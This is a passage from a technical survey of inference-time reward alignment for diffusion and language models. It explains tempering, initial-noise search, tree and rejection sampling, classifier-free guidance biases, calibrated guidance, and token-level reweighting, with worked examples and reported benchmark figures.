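where pᵢ is the base model's distribution of states with i steps to go, x̂₀ is the guess at the clean output, and λᵢ rises from 0 at the start to 1 at the end. This is called tempering. Halving the exponent, for example, turns the weights 8, 1, 1 and 0 into 2.83, 1, 1 and 0, which raises the effective sample size from 1.5 to 2.3.

Tempering needs no gradient, but DAS also shifts its proposals along the reward's gradient, so the complete method is not derivative-free. Kim, Kim and Park report that DAS matches or exceeds the rewards of fine-tuned models while preserving diversity.

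A test in *Diffusion Tree Sampling* gives a better idea of what tempering contributes, because it includes a similar method with gradients but no tempering. The task was to generate images from one class at a time of CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. Tempering brought the samples closer to the intended distribution, reducing the Fréchet inception distance between generated and real images (lower is better) from 0.487 to 0.241 and raising diversity from 0.469 to 0.530. But it also lowered the average reward, the classifier's log-probability for the class, from −0.05 to −0.58.

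### Better starting points

Resampling can only copy existing samples. If one starting point in a thousand leads to a good image, there is a 96% chance that none of 40 random starting points will. The starting point may matter little in models that add noise at every step. It matters much more in fast generators such as FLUX, which follow nearly straight paths from noise to image, and their first guess at the final image is also clearer.

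*Ψ-Sampler* (Yoon, Min et al., 2025) uses half of its computation to find good starting noise. It runs a Markov chain over the initial noise, and the chain's target is the normal distribution multiplied by exp(r(x̂₀)/β). The initial noise for FLUX has 65,536 dimensions, and an ordinary chain in that many dimensions rejects nearly all proposals unless its steps are tiny. To propose a step, Ψ-Sampler shrinks the current noise slightly, adds enough fresh noise to restore its normal distribution, and shifts the result along the reward's gradient. The chain can then take large steps and still accept a reasonable share of them. Without the shift, the proposal would need only the reward's values, but Yoon and colleagues consider that version less efficient.

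They compared three ways of choosing the starting points. Each was followed by sequential Monte Carlo with gradient-based proposals, and all three used the same total number of evaluations. The tasks were placing objects in given boxes, generating a given number of objects, and producing attractive images.

| Measure | Random starts | Best of many random starts | Ψ-Sampler |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overlap with target boxes | 0.417 | 0.425 | 0.467 |
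| Counting error (lower is better) | 1.80 | 1.08 | 0.85 |
| Exact count, by a separate counting model | 27.5% | 12.5% | 32.5% |
| Aesthetic rating | 6.85 | 6.88 | 7.01 |

Keeping the best of many random starts needs no gradient, and it achieved most of the reduction in counting error. According to the separate model, the average error fell from 5.3 to 3.7 objects, but the share of images with exactly the right count also fell, by more than half.

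A chain that improves its starting point in small moves can get stuck. If an image has two of four objects in the right places, reaching an arrangement with all four may require passing through worse ones. *Parallel Tempering Initial Sampling in Inference-Time Reward Alignment* (Oh, Kim and Lee, 2026) therefore runs four chains at different temperatures, for example β, 2β, 4β and 8β. The hotter chains respond less to the reward and move more freely. Every few steps, neighbouring chains may swap states. Chains at temperatures β and 2β always swap if the hotter one has the higher reward. If its reward is lower by d, they swap with probability exp(−d/(2β)).

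On 30 difficult counting prompts, this method, PATHS, had an average error of 1.7 objects, compared with 2.5 for the best of four independent chains and 4.2 for Ψ-Sampler. The swaps therefore helped beyond the effect of running more chains. On 30 simple prompts the order was reversed, with errors of 0.96 for PATHS, 0.76 for the independent chains and 0.64 for Ψ-Sampler. For difficult layouts, PATHS hardly improved on random starts (0.266 against 0.261).

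All methods in the test had 1,000 reward evaluations, and PATHS also uses gradients. Random starts gave an error of 3.3 on difficult counting prompts, so Ψ-Sampler made the error worse, unlike in Yoon and colleagues' own results. The prompt sets are small, and the benefit of a better start seems to depend heavily on which prompts they contain.

### Learning where to propose

Sequential Monte Carlo uses the base model to propose the next state and applies the reward only afterwards. If good next states are rare, most proposals are wasted. Wang and colleagues train a small network, called a twisting function, to shift the proposals towards promising states. With the ideal twisting function, exp(v/β), all complete paths would have the same weight, and resampling would be unnecessary.

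Training uses only the reward's values, not its gradients, and alternates between two stages. The first generates a set of particles with the current twisting function and computes their weights. The second raises the weights to a power between 0 and 1, chosen so that the reweighted particles stay within a set KL divergence of the current sampler, and trains the network to make the heavily weighted paths more likely. This limit, called a trust region, prevents one or two particles with very large weights from dominating the training.

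Wang and colleagues tested text generation with MDLM, using three rounds of 16 particles for the learned proposals and 48 samples for the other methods. The main reward was low perplexity, which means that the text is predictable to another language model. Perplexity was 29.8 with the learned proposals, 36.7 with Feynman–Kac steering and 44.1 with best-of-N. Diversity was also lowest with the learned proposals, with a share of distinct word pairs of 0.774, compared with 0.831 for steering and 0.852 for best-of-N.

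The image results on SD v1.5 were also mixed. With eight samples in total, the method's learned proposals reached 0.979 on ImageReward, the reward they were trained on, compared with 0.945 for best-of-8. But the method scored lower than best-of-8 on GenEval (0.601 against 0.670) and on HPS, a different model of human preferences (0.270 against 0.276).

### Remembering earlier runs

The samplers described so far discard what they have learned about partial outputs once a run is over. *Diffusion Tree Sampling* stores it in a tree, in which each node is a partial output and each branch a denoising step. The algorithm repeats four operations:

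1. Select: starting at the root, move from node to node, choosing each branch with probability proportional to exp(v̂/β).
2. Expand: at a node that still has room for another branch, draw a new next state from the base model. Nodes with more visits may have more branches.
3. Roll out: let the base model finish the output from there, and add the whole path to the tree.
4. Back up: compute the exact reward of the finished output and use the recursion for soft values to update every node on the path.

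Suppose the first run from start A ends with reward 0 and the first run from B with reward 1. At β = 1, the tree then chooses A with probability 1/(1 + e) ≈ 0.27. If a later run from A ends with reward 2, A's estimated value rises to 1.43 and the probability rises to 0.61, the correct value. An early error therefore doesn't permanently remove A, though it might in sequential Monte Carlo. As the number of runs grows, the samples approach the tilted distribution.

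In the CIFAR-10 test, with a million network runs per method, tree sampling produced images closer to real ones (a distance of 0.195) than DAS (0.241) or derivative-free sequential Monte Carlo (0.313). Across the image-class tests, tree sampling matched the best competing method with up to ten times less computation. A greedy version, which always follows the branch with the highest soft value, matched best-of-N on text-to-image and text tasks with up to five times less computation.

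These savings depend on many runs for the same prompt and reward, since a new prompt needs a new tree. The runs also build on one another, so they are harder to parallelize. Once the tree exists, sampling from it needs no more network runs, but a large set of samples will contain repeats.

### Rejection at every step

Rejection sampling avoids copies, but it may need a huge number of draws when applied to whole outputs. If we accept or reject each denoising step instead, the total number of draws is the sum of the draws needed at each step, rather than their product. At each step, the sampler proposes a next state from the base model and accepts it with probability exp((v̂ − v_max)/β), where v̂ is the proposed state's estimated value and v_max is the highest possible value. If the estimated values are correct, the result is an exact sample from the tilted distribution.

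Even so, v_max may be far above any value reachable from the current state. *Learnable Chernoff Baselines for Provable Inference-Time Alignment* (Madhow, Liang and colleagues, 2026) replaces v_max with a learned baseline that depends on the current state. Suppose v_max is 2 but most next states have values near 1. At β = 1, the sampler would accept a typical proposal with probability exp(1 − 2) ≈ 0.37 and need about 2.7 draws per step. A baseline of 1.1 would raise the probability to exp(1 − 1.1) ≈ 0.90 and reduce the number of draws to about 1.1.

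The method has a small error because the acceptance probability can't exceed one, so a next state with a value above the baseline comes up less often than it should. The user sets a limit δ on how often this may happen. Lowering δ raises the baseline and reduces the error, but requires more draws. Madhow and colleagues prove a bound on the total error for finite δ, whereas the usual guarantees for sequential Monte Carlo require the number of particles to grow without limit.

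The bound limits the difference between the method and exact rejection sampling with the same estimated values. Errors in those values add to this difference, and the bound on their effect grows quickly as β falls. If rewards lie between −1 and 1, this second bound multiplies the size of the value errors by e⁴/2 ≈ 27 at β = 0.5, and by about 240 million at β = 0.1.

On a two-dimensional mixture of Gaussians, the learned baselines needed 7 times fewer calls to the base model than best-of-N, and 12.5 times fewer than exact rejection sampling, for similar results. With LLaDA and a fixed prompt, they needed 20% to 40% fewer calls than best-of-N. The value estimates and baselines have to be trained on sample runs beforehand, so the method makes most sense for drawing many samples with the same reward.

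## What do gradients of the reward add, and what do they distort?

Derivative-free samplers can only choose among the next states that the base model proposes. If we can differentiate the reward, its gradient shows how to change every pixel of a noisy image to raise the reward. A sampler can then shift each step in that direction without drawing extra candidates. Shifting by the gradient of the true soft value would produce samples from the tilted distribution. Common methods use something easier to compute instead, so their samples follow a different distribution.

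### Classifier guidance

A diffusion network's guess at the clean image also gives the gradient of the log-density of noisy images. With xᵢ = aᵢ·x₀ + √(1 − aᵢ²)·ε as before, and x̂₀ for the guess,

∇ log p(xᵢ) = (aᵢ·x̂₀ − xᵢ) / (1 − aᵢ²).

The sampler needs nothing else from the network. To generate images with a label y, it needs the same gradient for p(xᵢ | y). Bayes' rule gives p(xᵢ | y) = p(xᵢ)·p(y | xᵢ)/p(y). If we take logarithms and differentiate, p(y) drops out because it doesn't depend on xᵢ:

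∇ log p(xᵢ | y) = ∇ log p(xᵢ) + ∇ log p(y | xᵢ).

In classifier guidance, the diffusion model supplies the first term on the right, and a classifier trained on noisy images supplies the second. For a general reward, exp(v(xᵢ)/β) replaces p(y | xᵢ), where v is the soft value, so the second term becomes ∇v(xᵢ)/β.

Uehara and colleagues treat gradient-based and derivative-free methods as approximations of the same tilted step. A denoising step draws the next state from a normal distribution with small variance σ², and v is nearly linear over such a short distance. Tilting a normal distribution by a linear reward shifts its mean, here by σ²·∇v/β, without changing its variance, as in the label-shift correction for numerical outcomes. Picking the best of 20 candidates would move the state by about 1.9σ along the gradient, however steep v is, while a gradient step can move it further with a single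 candidate.

### Classifier-free guidance

Training a classifier on noisy images is extra work, and text prompts don't form a fixed list of classes. Classifier-free guidance gets the missing term from the diffusion model itself, by rearranging Bayes' rule:

∇ log p(c | xᵢ) = ∇ log p(xᵢ | c) − ∇ log p(xᵢ),

where c is a label or prompt. During training, the program replaces c with a blank at random, so that one network learns to predict both with and without it. At each step of generation, the sampler runs the network both ways and uses

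∇ log p(xᵢ | c) + s·(∇ log p(xᵢ | c) − ∇ log p(xᵢ)).

Setting s = 0 gives ordinary conditional generation. Many papers quote 1 + s instead and call it the guidance scale.

Guidance greatly improves image quality. *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026) reports that for DiT-XL/2, a generator of ImageNet pictures, the Fréchet inception distance from real images fell from 9.62 without guidance to 2.27 at s = 0.5. *Classifier-Free Guidance is a Predictor-Corrector* (Bradley and Nakkiran, 2024) reports that text-to-image models without guidance tend to produce incoherent pictures that don't match the prompt, and that almost all modern ones use guidance.

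At any single noise level, the guided gradient is the gradient of the logarithm of p(xᵢ | c)^(1+s)·p(xᵢ)^(−s). *Progress by Pieces* (Park, Jang and colleagues, 2025) reports that later analyses showed, contrary to an early intuition, that the finished images do not generally follow the product distribution p(x | c)^(1+s)·p(x)^(−s). This product is a tilted distribution with base p(x | c), reward log p(c | x) and β = 1/s.

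### What classifier-free guidance samples instead

The product distribution is proportional to p(x)·p(c | x)^(1+s), so a noisy image should be weighted by the average of p(c | x₀)^(1+s) over the clean images x₀ it could become. Classifier-free guidance instead averages p(c | x₀) first and then raises the average to the power 1+s. Suppose s = 1, noisy image A is equally likely to become a clean image with p(c | x₀) = 0.9 or one with 0.1, and every clean image that B could become has 0.5. Both averages are 0.5, so guidance treats A and B alike. The averages of the squares are 0.41 for A and 0.25 for B, so A should get 1.64 times the weight of B. Geyfman, Draxler and colleagues (2026) prove in *Calibrated Test-Time Guidance for Bayesian Inference* that the two calculations agree for every noisy image only if p(c | x) is constant, in which case guidance does nothing.

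Bradley and Nakkiran give an exactly solvable example in one dimension. Both p(x) and p(x | c) are normal with mean zero, and their variances are 2 and 1, respectively. The product distribution is then normal with variance 2/(s + 2).

For a sampler that adds no fresh noise after the start, the guidance term is −s·x·a²/(1 + a²), because the two variances are 1 + a² and 1 when the data have been scaled by a and mixed with noise. Without this term, x would stay where it started, since the conditional variance is 1 at every noise level. With it, x shrinks so that x·(1 + a²)^(s/2) stays constant. Between pure noise (a = 0) and the finished sample (a = 1), x therefore shrinks by a factor of 2^(s/2), and the final variance is 2^(−s). For a sampler that adds fresh noise at every step, Bradley and Nakkiran derive a variance of (2 − 2^(−2s))/(2s + 1).

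| Strength s | Variance of product distribution | Guided, with fresh noise | Guided, without fresh noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.71 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.39 | 0.25 |
| 6 | 0.25 | 0.15 | 0.016 |

The two samplers produce the same distribution without guidance but different ones with it, both narrower than the product. The example uses exact gradients, so these errors don't come from the network.

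Jiang and Ma (2026), in *Analytic Distribution of Classifier-Free Guidance for Schedule Design*, derive a general formula for the sampler without fresh noise. Its output density is proportional to the product density times

exp(−½·s·(1 + s)·D(x)),

where D(x) adds up the squared difference between the conditional and unconditional gradients along the path that leads to x, with each moment weighted by the rate at which noise enters in the forward process. In the example at s = 2, the product density is proportional to exp(−x²), and the correction works out to another factor of exp(−x²). Together they give exp(−2x²), which has the variance of 0.25 in the table. Outputs are therefore rarer than the product distribution implies if the two predictions disagreed strongly on the way to them.

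Bradley and Nakkiran prove that, for very small steps, guidance with fresh noise at each step is equivalent to alternating two moves. One is a denoising step for p(x | c) without guidance. The other is a short random step towards the product distribution at the current noise level, but with strength 2s instead of s. The sampler takes only one such random step per noise level, which is too few to reach that distribution before the noise level changes.

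When the conditional distribution has several clusters, guidance also moves them. Pfrommer, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Mode Collapse in Diffusion Models under Classifier-Free Guidance*, solve a case in which p(x | c) has two equal clusters with variance 1, centred at −3 and 3, and p(x) is a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. This p(x) represents an unconditional model that has learned the data only coarsely, which they argue is realistic because unconditional samples look much worse than conditional ones. At s = 2, the product distribution has clusters at about −9 and 9. By their formula, the guided samples in the right-hand cluster have a median of 8.1, with a tail towards zero.

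Their analysis finds that guidance generally multiplies by 1 + s the features that distinguish a cluster from the average, and pulls samples towards the single output that the sampler produces when the initial noise is exactly zero. These effects would explain why strongly guided images have exaggerated features and little variety. The pull has a limit, so some variety remains. Pfrommer and colleagues observed both effects in large image models, though the second only to a limited degree.

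This means s can't be read as an inverse temperature, and changing the sampler can change the output distribution even at the same s. Classifier-free guidance can still be a good way to produce attractive pictures.

### Judging the average image

With an external reward, we need the gradient of the soft value, v(xᵢ). Diffusion posterior sampling (DPS), a widely used method, replaces v(xᵢ) with the reward of the current guess, r(x̂₀), and differentiates that. This is the posterior-mean approximation again, and it can push a sample in a useless direction.

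Suppose the only possible outputs are −3 and 3, with equal probability, and the reward is −x²/2. Both outputs have reward −4.5, so the tilted distribution equals the base distribution and the correct guidance is zero. But a noisy state that is equally likely to become either output has a guess of 0, whose reward is 0. DPS therefore pulls the sample towards such states, although 0 is not a possible output. Some later methods average the reward over a normal distribution around the guess, which doesn't solve the problem because that distribution is also centred on 0.

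Suppose one clean image has a higher reward than any other. If the guess for a noisy image is exactly that clean image, the approximation gives the noisy image the maximum value. Its true value must be lower, because the average includes worse endings. More computation doesn't help, because the approximation has no setting that would make it more accurate. This example is simplified from one by Geyfman and colleagues, who also show that the failure is general.

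### Calibrated guidance

Geyfman and colleagues' alternative, Calibrated Bayesian Guidance, corrects the guess itself. At each step, it samples K possible endings x⁽¹⁾, …, x⁽ᴷ⁾ of the noisy image, gives each the weight wₖ = exp(r(x⁽ᵏ⁾)/β), and replaces the network's guess with the weighted average

Σₖ wₖ·x⁽ᵏ⁾ / Σₖ wₖ.

The sampler then continues as usual. At any temperature, this average approaches the correct guess for the tilted distribution as K grows. In the example with outputs −3 and 3, all the weights are equal, so the guess doesn't change.

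This version uses only the reward's values. Geyfman and colleagues tried another that differentiates the reward at the sampled endings, and it did worse. If the reward has a sharp peak, the gradients near it are large and vary a lot between samples, while a weighted average always stays within the range of the sampled endings.

To save computation, Geyfman and colleagues draw the endings from a network that finishes an image in a single step. Because this network gives only one ending for each noisy image, they add fresh noise to that ending, up to the current noise level, and apply the network again. They have no proof that this gives the right spread of endings, but on one task it matched full runs of the diffusion model.

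Five statistical problems with known solutions tested whether the samples follow the right distribution. A classifier trained to tell each method's samples from true ones would have an accuracy of 0.5 if the two were indistinguishable. With the best settings for each method, the average accuracy was 0.527 for calibrated guidance, 0.681 for the version with reward gradients and 0.803 for DPS. A standard Markov chain method scored 0.553. Calibrated guidance improved with more computation, while DPS and similar methods generally didn't. The endings could be sampled from exact formulas in these problems, so the test provides little information about errors in the one-step network.

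A second test reconstructed 100 images of black holes from radio-telescope measurements. The table gives the peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), which measures how close a reconstruction is to the true image, and the time per image. PnP-DM was the best of the earlier methods.

| Method | PSNR | Time |
|---|---|---|
| DPS | 25.86 | 24 s |
| PnP-DM | 26.07 | 45 s |
| Calibrated, K = 128 | 25.36 | 48 s |
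| Calibrated, K = 512 | 26.10 | 2.9 min |
| Calibrated, K = 4,096 | 26.39 | 22.9 min |
| Calibrated, K = 65,536 | 27.08 | about 6 h |

Calibrated guidance's best PSNR is one decibel above PnP-DM's, or about a fifth less squared error, but takes about 480 times as long. At equal time, calibrated guidance is slightly worse than both DPS and PnP-DM. PSNR compares each reconstruction with a single true image, so it can't show whether the method represents the remaining uncertainty correctly. The five statistical problems provide better evidence of whether it does.

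The method also fails when good endings are so rare that the K samples include none. A biased gradient can still point towards good endings, and Geyfman and colleagues acknowledge that methods that over-optimise the reward can do better on the task's own measure in such cases.

### A cheaper gradient

DPS is also slow. The reward depends on the noisy image xᵢ through the guess, so we have to multiply d, the gradient of r/β at the guess, by a matrix that describes how the guess changes with xᵢ. The guess already contains first derivatives of the log-density, so this matrix contains second derivatives. The usual way to compute the product is to differentiate through the whole diffusion network, which takes a lot of time and memory.

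Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Weighted Sampling via Score-based Generative Models*, avoid this with a method called LAGS. Because the matrix is symmetric, its product with d equals the change in the guess when the noisy image moves along d:

( x̂₀(xᵢ + ε·d) − x̂₀(xᵢ) ) / ε,

for a small number ε. This takes one more run of the network and no differentiation through it. The reward itself must still have a gradient.

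LAGS also weakens the guidance while the guess is unreliable. It multiplies the guidance term by aᵢ⁴/(aᵢ⁴ + c·(1 − aᵢ²)²), with c = 10 in the main tests. This factor is 0.09 when noise makes up half of the variance (aᵢ² = 0.5) and 0.89 when noise makes up a tenth (aᵢ² = 0.9).

The main tests used Stable Diffusion XL with PickScore, a model of human preferences, as the reward. An image took 85 seconds with LAGS and 32 seconds without guidance. DPS took 1.2 times as long as LAGS. FreeDoM, which repeats some of the steps, took 1.9 times as long as LAGS, and DAS, the particle method with tempering, took 4.7 times as long. LAGS scored highest on PickScore and on HPS, a preference model that it hadn't used for guidance. DAS was slightly ahead on ImageReward and on CLIP's measure of how well images match their prompts.

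Most of the time LAGS saves relative to DAS comes from using one particle instead of several. With a single particle, DAS took only 1.2 times as long as LAGS, so replacing the differentiation saves about a sixth of the running time. LAGS keeps the posterior-mean approximation, so its samples still don't converge to the tilted distribution. But on a two-dimensional problem with a known target, its samples were closer to the target than those from DPS, FreeDoM and DAS.

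### Training the guiding classifier on guided samples

If the reward has no gradient, we can train a network to predict it from noisy images and differentiate the network. The network is trained on noisy images from the base model, but during sampling it is applied to images that its own guidance has already altered. It may be wrong on these images even if it is accurate on the base model's, and each wrong gradient moves the sample further from the training data.

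The mismatch grows as β falls. *Efficient Controllable Diffusion via Optimal Classifier Guidance* (Oertell, Sun and colleagues, 2025) points out that an image can be up to exp(R/β) times as probable under guidance as under the base model, where R is the range of the reward. With R = 1, this limit is about 2.7 at β = 1 and 22,000 at β = 0.1. An image that is common under guidance may then be almost absent from the training data.

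Their method, SLCD, repeatedly adds guided samples to the training data:

1. Guide the base model with the current classifier down to a randomly chosen noise level.
2. Let the base model finish the image without guidance, and compute its reward.
3. Add the noisy image and the reward to all the data collected so far, and retrain the classifier.

The guided part of the run produces noisy images like those the classifier will receive in use. The unguided part is necessary because the soft value is an average over the final images the base model would generate from the noisy one. As in *Q♯*, the classifier learns the whole distribution of the final reward, here as a probability for each of several bins, so the user can change the temperature without retraining.

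Oertell and colleagues prove that the KL divergence from the tilted distribution shrinks as the rounds continue, apart from a small error in the starting noise. The proof assumes that whenever two classifiers give similar probabilities, their gradients are also similar. This is a strong assumption because a function can be close to the true one and still have small, steep ripples, and guidance uses only the gradients.

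They compared SLCD with SVDD, the sampler that picks the best of several candidates at each step, on four of the tasks that Li and colleagues had used. The table lists SLCD's median rewards next to the earlier figures.

| Task | Base model | SVDD, one-step guess | SLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images: compressibility | −101.4 | −51.1 | −13.6 |
| Images: aesthetic rating | 5.62 | 6.14 | 6.31 |
| DNA: enhancer activity | 0.12 | 5.35 | 7.40 |
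| RNA: ribosomal load | 0.41 | 1.21 | 1.31 |

SLCD took only slightly longer per image than the base model (6.06 seconds against 5.99) because its classifier is small. These times exclude training the classifier. The reward rose over the first few rounds of retraining, which supports the idea that the mismatch matters.

Higher rewards alone don't show that SLCD is closer to the tilted distribution, since a lower β would also raise them. Oertell and colleagues therefore compared the methods at equal reward, and SLCD's images stayed closer to the base model's. On the compressibility task, strong guidance still reduced the file size of many images by shrinking the subject, pushing it to the edge of the frame or simplifying the scene.

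## How is a language model reweighted token by token?

An autoregressive language model has no noisy image for a gradient to push, but before each token it gives a probability to every candidate in its vocabulary. A sampler can reweight these probabilities directly. Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation*, write down a rule that many token-level methods share. For each candidate token xₜ, the sampler computes

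log p(xₜ | x₁…xₜ₋₁) + w·r(x₁…xₜ)

and then turns the results into probabilities that sum to one over the vocabulary. The reward r applies to the text so far with the candidate added, and the weight w corresponds to 1/β. This is the calculation from the example with three responses, applied to tokens. Unlike a single fixed bias on the vocabulary, the reward changes with the text.

The normalising constant is now a sum over perhaps 50,000 tokens, so a program can compute it exactly, as it can for a classifier. But the rule reproduces the tilted distribution only if r is the soft value, which accounts for how the text might end. Running a reward model separately on 50,000 candidates would also be far too slow, so ARGS, a method from 2024, scores only the few most likely tokens. Chittepu and colleagues instead trained a network that returns the values of all possible next tokens in one run.

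### Rewards for unfinished text

ARGS scores the unfinished text, or prefix, with an ordinary reward model trained only on complete responses. The model may give a low reward to a medical answer that begins "It depends on" because it is incomplete, even though a careful explanation could follow. It may also give a high reward to a confident opening because the mistake comes later.

*Test-time reward-guided alignment of language models by importance sampling on pre-logit space* (Kanai, Yoshida and colleagues, 2025) tested ARGS with three language models, two reward models and two sets of prompts. ARGS had a lower average reward than best-of-1,024 in all twelve combinations, in one case −11.97 against −1.78. Part of the gap arises because ARGS generates only one response, but Kanai and colleagues mainly attribute it to scoring prefixes with a reward meant for full responses.

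ARGS did better in *Gradient-Guided Reward Optimization for Inference-time Alignment* (Lin and Zhang, 2026), which tested it on Llama-3.1-8B with a different reward model. ARGS raised accuracy on MMLU-Pro, a difficult knowledge and reasoning test, from 44.1% to 51.4%, close to the 52.5% of best-of-64. In a safety test where an attacker writes the beginning of a harmful response, attacks succeeded 54.0% of the time against the unguided model, 43.1% with ARGS and 34.3% with best-of-64. A full-response reward can therefore be useful on prefixes, but results vary a lot between reward models and tasks.

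One remedy is controlled decoding, a 2023 method that trains a network to predict the future reward from a prefix. It uses the regression on final rewards described earlier, so it learns the average reward instead of the soft value. A related method, PARGS, trains on pairs of prefixes and assumes that the prefix of the better response is also better. That assumption fails if the worse response went wrong only in its last sentence.

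Chittepu and colleagues compared the three methods on Llama-3.2-3B, using 1,024 prompts from a safety dataset. GPT-4o-mini rated controlled decoding the best. A separate reward model scored all three as less helpful but more harmless than the unguided model, and best-of-N balanced helpfulness and harmlessness better than any of them.

GenARM uses a reward that is a sum of terms log g(xₜ | x₁…xₜ₋₁), one per token, where g is a second language model. Training on preferences adjusts g so that the better of two responses gets the higher total. The sampler adds w·log g to log p, and one run of g scores every possible next token. Prefixes are therefore easy to evaluate, but their scores may not correctly reflect the rewards of their possible endings. Even if g fitted the rewards of complete responses perfectly, its terms would count every possible ending equally, while the soft value gives more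 weight to endings that the base model is likely to generate.

### How small errors add up

Even an accurate value network can skew the samples if it makes a small error at every token. *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* gives an example in which the base model writes random strings of the letters a, b and c, and the reward forbids c. The correct sampler chooses a and b equally often. Suppose the estimate of exp(v/β), where v is the soft value, is 10% too high whenever the last letter is a. The sampler then chooses a with probability 1.1/2.1 ≈ 0.524.

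In a string of 100 letters, this gives 52.4 a's on average instead of 50, which is hard to notice because the standard deviation is 5. In a string of 10,000 letters, the average is 5,238 instead of 5,000, and the standard deviation is only 50, so the sampler's strings hardly overlap with the correct ones. In general, the distance between the two distributions grows with the square root of the length until it reaches its maximum.

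An estimate can also come too late. If a bad token lowers the network's estimate only after the next token is added, all candidates for the current position have the same estimated value, and the sampler behaves like the base model. The late estimate is still useful information, but a sampler that only adds tokens can't use it to go back and replace the bad one.

The paper's algorithm, VGB, can therefore delete tokens. Let V̂ be the estimate of exp(v/β). From any prefix, one move works as follows:

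1. Give each possible next token the weight p(token | prefix)·V̂(prefix with the token added).
2. Give the deletion of the last token the weight V̂(prefix).
3. Choose one of these moves with probability proportional to its weight.

If V̂ is too high for some prefix, the sampler enters that prefix too often, but it also deletes the prefix's last token too often. In the long run these errors cancel, so the sampler visits each finished text in proportion to p(x)·exp(r(x)/β), provided it uses the exact reward for finished texts.

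Backtracking takes many extra moves. When the values are correct, the recursion for soft values makes the weights for adding a token sum to the weight for deleting one. The text is then equally likely to grow or shrink at each move, so reaching length H takes H² moves on average, or 10,000 moves for 100 tokens.

By the main theorem, if every estimate is within a factor of 1 + ε of the true value, the number of moves needed to get close to the tilted distribution grows roughly as H²·(1 + ε)⁴. The text may still be unfinished after that many moves, so the sampler may have to repeat the run, which raises the total to about H³. According to the paper, a small change to the algorithm would bring it back to H². By comparison, rejection sampling of whole texts can take a number of draws that grows exponentially with length.

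A second theorem only requires the ratio between estimated and true values to be close to one on average over texts from the tilted distribution. It guarantees only that the sampler doesn't produce typical texts from that distribution far too rarely. Its bound on the number of moves grows as H⁵. A trained value network may not meet even this condition. Regression keeps the average squared error small, and the paper shows that under some natural conditions of this kind, no efficient algorithm is guaranteed to work.

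In the experiments, the sampler stopped as soon as it finished a text, which saves time but can bias the results. With a trained value network on the three-letter task, VGB came closer to the correct distribution than a sampler without backtracking, and its advantage grew with length. In another experiment, Qwen2.5-0.5B wrote test cases for a Python function. VGB's error in the distribution of test-case lengths was 69.8, compared with 92.2 without backtracking. The two methods were about equal in the types of objects they used and in the share of distinct test cases (37.4% and 37.0%).

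VGB can also work without a trained value network. In one task, the model had to write 32 tokens of English without the letter "e". The usual method blocks every token that contains an "e", which can force the model into awkward sentences. VGB instead used a simple estimate of the value. The estimate is zero if an "e" has appeared, and otherwise falls by a constant factor for each token still to come. GPT-4o-mini judged VGB's sentences more coherent than the usual method's for a wide range of values of this factor. These are short texts from small models, and the improvements mostly required more computation.

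### Adding noise before the last layer

Kanai and colleagues' method, AISP, needs neither a value network nor rewards for prefixes. It changes the vector that enters the model's output layer, from which that layer computes the probabilities of all tokens. The method works in rounds:

1. Draw n sequences of random noise, with one vector for each token position, from a normal distribution with mean u. In the first round, u is zero.
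2. Generate one response per sequence by adding the noise and always taking the most likely token.
3. Compute each response's reward and give its noise sequence a weight proportional to exp(r/β), corrected for the fact that the noise was centred on u instead of zero.
4. Set u to the weighted average of the noise sequences, and repeat.

Suppose the noise were a single number, and the first round produced −1, 0.5 and 1 with rewards 0, 1 and 2. At β = 1 the weights are 1, 2.72 and 7.39, so the new mean is about 0.70. The next round's samples are therefore drawn around the region where the rewards were higher.

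AISP tilts the distribution of the noise, so its responses do not necessarily follow the tilted distribution of the base model. It also returns the best response from all rounds. With one round and a very small β, it is best-of-N with candidates generated by noise.

The main test compared AISP, using 32 rounds of 32 responses, with best-of-1,024. AISP had the higher average reward in all twelve combinations of language model, reward model and prompt set. Kanai and colleagues report improvements of up to about 40%, which matches the rise from −2.38 to −1.39 for Llama-3-8B on one set of prompts. Such percentages mean little because the zero point of a preference reward is arbitrary.

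AISP's gain in quality was smaller than its gain in reward suggests. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a reward difference of 0.99 on every prompt would mean that people prefer AISP's response 73% of the time. GPT-4 preferred AISP's response in 51.3% of cases and best-of-1,024's in 42.0%, and the rest were draws, so AISP won 55% of the decided comparisons. Over all twelve combinations, AISP won more comparisons in nine, tied in two and lost narrowly in one.

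The rounds have to run one after another, but a server can work on several prompts at once. Processing four prompts together with eight samples each took 9.35 seconds per prompt, compared with 6.83 for best-of-32. Grouping prompts of similar length reduced the method's time to 7.38 seconds. The method requires access to the model's internals, so it can't be used through an interface that returns only text.

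### Guidance from a small aligned model

A small model that developers have already fine-tuned can also guide a larger one. Let s be the small model before alignment and a the same model afterwards. The sampler adds the difference between their log-probabilities to that of the large model:

log p(xₜ | x₁…xₜ₋₁) + log a(xₜ | x₁…xₜ₋₁) − log s(xₜ | x₁…xₜ₋₁).

Suppose the large model gives "Sure" a probability of 0.4 and "Sorry" 0.1. If alignment halved the small model's probability of "Sure" and tripled that of "Sorry", applying the same factors to the large model's probabilities gives new weights of 0.2 and 0.3. DExperts, a 2021 method, already combined a large model with a small "expert" and "anti-expert" in this way.

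The difference also has a meaning in terms of soft values. If fine-tuning found the exact optimum of the KL-penalised objective, then a is the tilted version of s, and

log a(xₜ | x₁…xₜ₋₁) − log s(xₜ | x₁…xₜ₋₁) = (v(x₁…xₜ) − v(x₁…xₜ₋₁))/β.

The last term is the same for every candidate, so it cancels, and the sampler uses the soft value without a separate value network. But this value averages over the endings that the small model would write, so it is exact for the large model only if both models would continue the text in the same way.

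*Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* gives a reason such implicit values may work better than trained ones. If the estimated values are the exact values for some other reward, their errors don't build up over the text. Values estimated separately by regression lack this consistency.

Nudging is simpler and needs only one small model, the aligned one. When the large model's most likely token has a probability below a threshold, such as 0.4, the small model chooses the token instead. Hammal, Zweigenbaum and Corro (2026), in *On the Rejection Criterion for Proxy-based Test-time Alignment*, show that nudging and the log-ratio method can be described by similar probabilistic models that differ only in when they reject the large model's token. They argue that low confidence is a poor reason to reject a token, since a model may be unsure only because there are several good ways to phrase the same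 thing. Their own criterion did better on several datasets.

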